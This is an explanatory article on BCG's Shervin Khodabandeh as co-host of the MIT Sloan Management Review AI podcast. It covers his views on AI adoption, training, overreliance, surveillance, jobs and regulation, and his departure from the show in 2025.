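In a conversation with Strong, Ransbotham pointed out that two of the three words in the podcast's name are human and one is technology. Khodabandeh said this was close to BCG's 10/20/70 rule and suggested "Two-Thirds Human" as the title for a book the two might write.

Suppose a retailer has $10 million for an AI system that predicts how much stock each store will need. The retailer and the uses of the money are invented, and only the percentages come from BCG.

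| Part of the work | Share | Amount | What it might pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | $1 million | Building or licensing the forecasting model |
| Data and technology | 20% | $2 million | Cleaning sales records and connecting the model to the ordering software |
| People and ways of working | 70% | $7 million | Training store managers, changing who decides on orders, and testing the new process |

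If the model costs twice as much as planned, the whole project costs 10% more. If the work with people runs over by half, the project costs 35% more. By this rule, a company that has spent $10 million on models, data and software has covered only 30% of the full cost and would still have about $23 million to spend on people.

A rule of thumb cannsupport figures that exact. Khodabandeh was also describing how the work divides, not a budget. Much of the 70% may be the time of managers and staff already on the payroll, whose hours a company might never count as spending on AI.

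Raffaella Sadun, a Harvard Business School professor who studies how companies adopt technology, supports a weaker version of the rule. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Reskilling the Workforce With AI*, the first episode of the 2025 season, Khodabandeh told her that most companies struggle with organization and the nature of work, and that "the real hidden value" lies there. Sadun said that managing this change is as important as the technology and data, which gives it well under the rule's 70%, and that companies often neglect it.

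### People who love to learn

When Strong asked about favorite episodes, Khodabandeh named two ideas from guests that had proved true in his own work. One came from Amit Shah, then president of the flower and gift company 1-800-Flowers. When asked what technical backgrounds he looked for, Shah had said he wanted "people who love to learn". Khodabandeh said companies now similarly tell him they want people who are open and curious.

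He and Ransbotham repeated the advice in their 2024 article for BCG, using Shah's phrase "learning quotient" for the capacity to adapt to new conditions. They added a point from Colin Lenaghan of PepsiCo that a company should bring together people with different skills and does not need a single "AI unicorn".

This advice is hard to disagree with, which limits its use. Ransbotham made a similar objection on the show when a guest recommended a flexible workforce, comparing the advice to "buy low and sell high". Khodabandeh agreed that adaptability is a goal and that the question is how people acquire it. His answer was education, and he recalled learning spreadsheets as a young consultant, partly in classes and partly by using them.

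The second idea was "the first day is the worst day", a phrase from Gina Chung, formerly a vice president of innovation at DHL. Khodabandeh said it comes up a lot in his work. He and Ransbotham explain that an algorithm in a pilot takes in more data and learns from the workers who use it, until it is accurate enough for them to rely on. A company should therefore not abandon a system because its first results are poor.

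The lesson holds only if someone keeps improving the system, as Walmart had to do with its stocking system during the pandemic. Users' expectations can also rise. Ransbotham told Strong that one class he showed a language model to thought it was amazing, while a class a year later thought the same model was garbage.

### Training as the start of responsible AI

Responsible AI, the principles and checks a company uses to limit harms from its AI, was a regular subject on the podcast. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a human rights lawyer who led AI work at the World Economic Forum at the time, discussed it in the last episode of the first season. Khodabandeh asked her whether most of the difficulty in governing AI comes from people not understanding it. She agreed that training matters but said governing AI also takes organizational change and careful product design, from the first idea to release and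 perhaps beyond (MIT Sloan Management Review).

Khodabandeh warned against letting understanding and governance fall so far behind that AI becomes a black box with "a huge activation energy" (in chemistry, the energy needed to start a reaction) for anyone trying to catch up. He wanted companies to train almost everyone, and called this "almost first steps" to take before they get too far ahead with the technology.

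He was more specific in autumn 2024, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Risks of Too Much AI*, with Jeremy Kahn of Fortune as the guest. Khodabandeh wanted companies to sort possible uses of generative AI by risk. Some would be "no-fly zones", and he agreed with Ransbotham that fraud detection was one. Others would be safe enough for staff to use AI fairly freely. In the rest, people and AI would work together, and the company would work out what could go wrong, what limits to set and what each type of user needed to learn. This plan is more useful than a single course for all employees. He said BCG had developed such training for itself, but he did not think a typical company had it.

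### Relying on AI too much

Kahn worried most that people would accept a chatbot's fluent answers without asking where the information came from, and would lose the habit of thinking critically. Khodabandeh agreed and cited an experiment BCG had run with researchers at MIT, Harvard and Wharton, in which about a thousand consultants worked with ChatGPT. He said the consultants did better on tasks that called for broad creative thinking, but relied on it too much for business problems, where it reinforced wrong answers.

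He concluded that "for sure, we've seen it will take critical thinking away", which goes further than the experiment as he described it. Accepting a wrong answer during a test does not show that people have become worse at thinking. Showing that would require testing the same people later without the tool.

Khodabandeh said he got the best results by treating a chatbot like a young associate and challenging its work. Kahn instead thought people should write the first draft themselves and have AI criticize it as a senior colleague would, to protect their skills. Khodabandeh said he agreed, and gave an example closer to Kahn's approach than to his own, in which his son learned a method from ChatGPT, solved the math problem alone and then asked for criticism.

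Khodabandeh also expected, with concern, that the small group of companies gaining significantly from AI, about one in ten in 2020, would shrink as the leaders pulled further ahead. BCG's later counts use different measures, so they do not show whether the group shrank.

### Surveillance and power

The sharpest disagreement was in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Protecting Society From AI Harms* (2023), a two-part conversation with Damini Satija and Matt Mahmoudi, who study technology at the human rights organization Amnesty International. Satija described a San Francisco tool meant to help social workers discuss housing needs with applicants. The social workers instead used its output to decide who got housing assistance. Satija warned against looking only for what was wrong with the AI, because that can lead people to expect a purely technical fix.

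Khodabandeh challenged this, asking "why wouldn't part of the fix, at least, be technological?" Satija accepted that developers can reduce bias in a tool, but said people can still use the improved tool to discriminate or spy on others. A family that has lost its benefits may also be unable to pay the rent, even if the agency later drops the algorithm. Khodabandeh replied that he did not want technology to fix everything. He suggested safeguards, prompts or extra data that would make it almost impossible for a social worker to let the tool decide (MIT Sloan Management Review).

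In the second part he asked whether the guests would accept facial recognition if, in ten or twenty years, it no longer made mistakes. Mahmoudi called the idea terrifying, because police could then find and target particular people on a huge scale, and accurate tools would make existing discrimination more effective. Khodabandeh agreed, and said that technology cannot be separated from its user, "the imbalance of power" and the possibility of corruption (MIT Sloan Management Review).

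This is a real concession, since better accuracy solves the problem only if mistakes cause it. He had said shortly before that he fully believed technology was part of the solution, and he did not take that back. The two views are compatible, because a housing agency can design a tool that is harder to misuse and a city can still decide that its police should not have facial recognition at all.

### Mistakes, jobs and regulation

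Rebecca Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society groups. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Sharing AI Mistakes*, from autumn 2024, she called for more openness about how AI performs once companies deploy it. Khodabandeh agreed enthusiastically. He said all AI systems make mistakes, and that if people are not hearing about them, "it's because somebody's hiding it". He thought large companies would earn more public trust by explaining what had gone wrong and how they were fixing it, and he hoped this would also make the debate between AI's supporters and critics less polarized.

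His example, a company's popular video about how it had messed up a customer's order, had nothing to do with AI. Finlay had a more practical suggestion, a shared system for reporting incidents, which her organization had helped researchers develop. A company that voluntarily admits a failure may lose business to a rival that keeps quiet, so companies are unlikely to be very open out of goodwill alone.

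Khodabandeh argued that AI will replace tasks, not whole workers. If AI takes over 30% of his tasks, he said, "You can't fire 30% of me", so a company can use the time for new work. This is true of one person, but if ten people do the same job and each loses 30% of the work, the employer can manage with seven. He acknowledged that executives could easily respond to a 12% productivity gain by planning for 12% fewer people, and he wanted them to look for growth as well. In the study he co-wrote the following year, some heavy users of AI agents expected to hire fewer entry-level staff.

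Finlay, Satija and Mahmoudi all wanted governments to regulate AI. Khodabandeh did not argue against this, but he emphasized culture and personal responsibility more than "just a bunch of regulations" and technical fixes. He compared AI to a car, which people should drive carefully whether or not the police are behind them. The comparison also supports regulation, since drivers must pass a test and obey speed limits, and he admitted that the limits matter.

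### The 2024 article's version of responsible AI

In their article, Khodabandeh and Ransbotham list misuse, bias, abuse and "ethical challenges" as risks of AI, and call responsible AI a constant theme of the podcast. Two of their three company examples are about using AI against bad behavior by people. Instagram uses it to detect offensive content, and Expedia saved more than $2 billion in one year by using it to block attempted fraud. Only the third example is about managing the risks of AI itself, with Airbnb bringing together teams that work on privacy, security, discrimination and trust.

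The article also quotes Satija on giving power to people who have had no voice in which technologies get developed, and presents this as "democratizing access to technology" in a passage about AI's benefits to society. On the podcast, Satija had introduced the idea by calling for people to "dismantle some of those power structures" behind the technology's development. Satija had also warned against always weighing benefits against risks, because society had done this with social media and ended up with hugely powerful corporations. The article does not mention that Satija was criticizing companies like some of those it praises.

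### The pace of AI and catastrophic risk

Strong asked both hosts what they had changed their minds about. Khodabandeh joked that working with Ransbotham was more fun than he had expected. Ransbotham said he had come to fear that AI was moving faster than organizations and consumers could digest, though he saw no hope of a pause. Khodabandeh asked, "You think we're going too fast?" but gave no view of his own.

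He came back to the subject with Sadun in 2025. He said computer vision took about 15 years to overtake people, while generative AI went from grade-school math to complex proofs in only months. He was still concerned about the growing gap between companies that adapt quickly and the rest. He expected "regulatory and social forces", as well as economic ones, to affect how fast work changes.

Sadun also described an experiment at a consumer goods company in which individuals using AI produced ideas as good on average as those of teams using AI, though the teams produced more of the very best ideas. Khodabandeh worried that research and marketing staff might stop needing each other and deal only with AI, which he called a "really, really scary effect".

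Khodabandeh does not discuss people losing control of AI or AI causing a global catastrophe in any of the seven transcripts from the episodes with Firth-Butterfield, Satija and Mahmoudi (two parts), Strong, Kahn, Finlay and Sadun. A few of his remarks come near the subject. He spoke of "the existential nature of the issue" with the Amnesty researchers, but he meant the imbalance of power over how AI is used. When Firth-Butterfield observed that the machines were not very clever yet, he joked, "And thank God for that".

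After the Kahn interview, Ransbotham contrasted the subtle risks Kahn had described with "robots are going to take over the world" scenarios. Khodabandeh said there was "so much overexuberance over AI" that some realism would help, and suggested imagining the most extreme negative outcome to start thinking about the opposite. He did not discuss takeover scenarios, but he may have done so in other episodes, since seven transcripts are a small part of a podcast that had probably passed 80 episodes by mid-2025.

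### The change of hosts in 2025

The last regular episode to credit Khodabandeh came out on June 11, 2025, and featured Julian Adams of the charity Stand Up To Cancer. On July 15, the podcast released a bonus episode from another MIT show, with notes that still named both hosts and both organizations. The notes listed September 16 as the return date for new episodes and did not mention any change, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's podcast feed.

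The September 16 episode opened season 12 with Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The episode notes list only MIT Sloan Management Review as producer and only Ransbotham as host. The magazine used the same credits on June 1, 2026. *Creating More, Not Less, With AI*, the magazine's November 25, 2025, episode, also has Ransbotham as host. In May 2026, BCG's page for the podcast still went only up to season 11.

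Searches found no public statement by Khodabandeh, Ransbotham or either organization explaining the change. BCG's name disappeared from the credits at the same time as Khodabandeh's, so the change involved more than the choice of host. The two men's research together did not end at once, since both helped write the study of AI agents that came out two months later.
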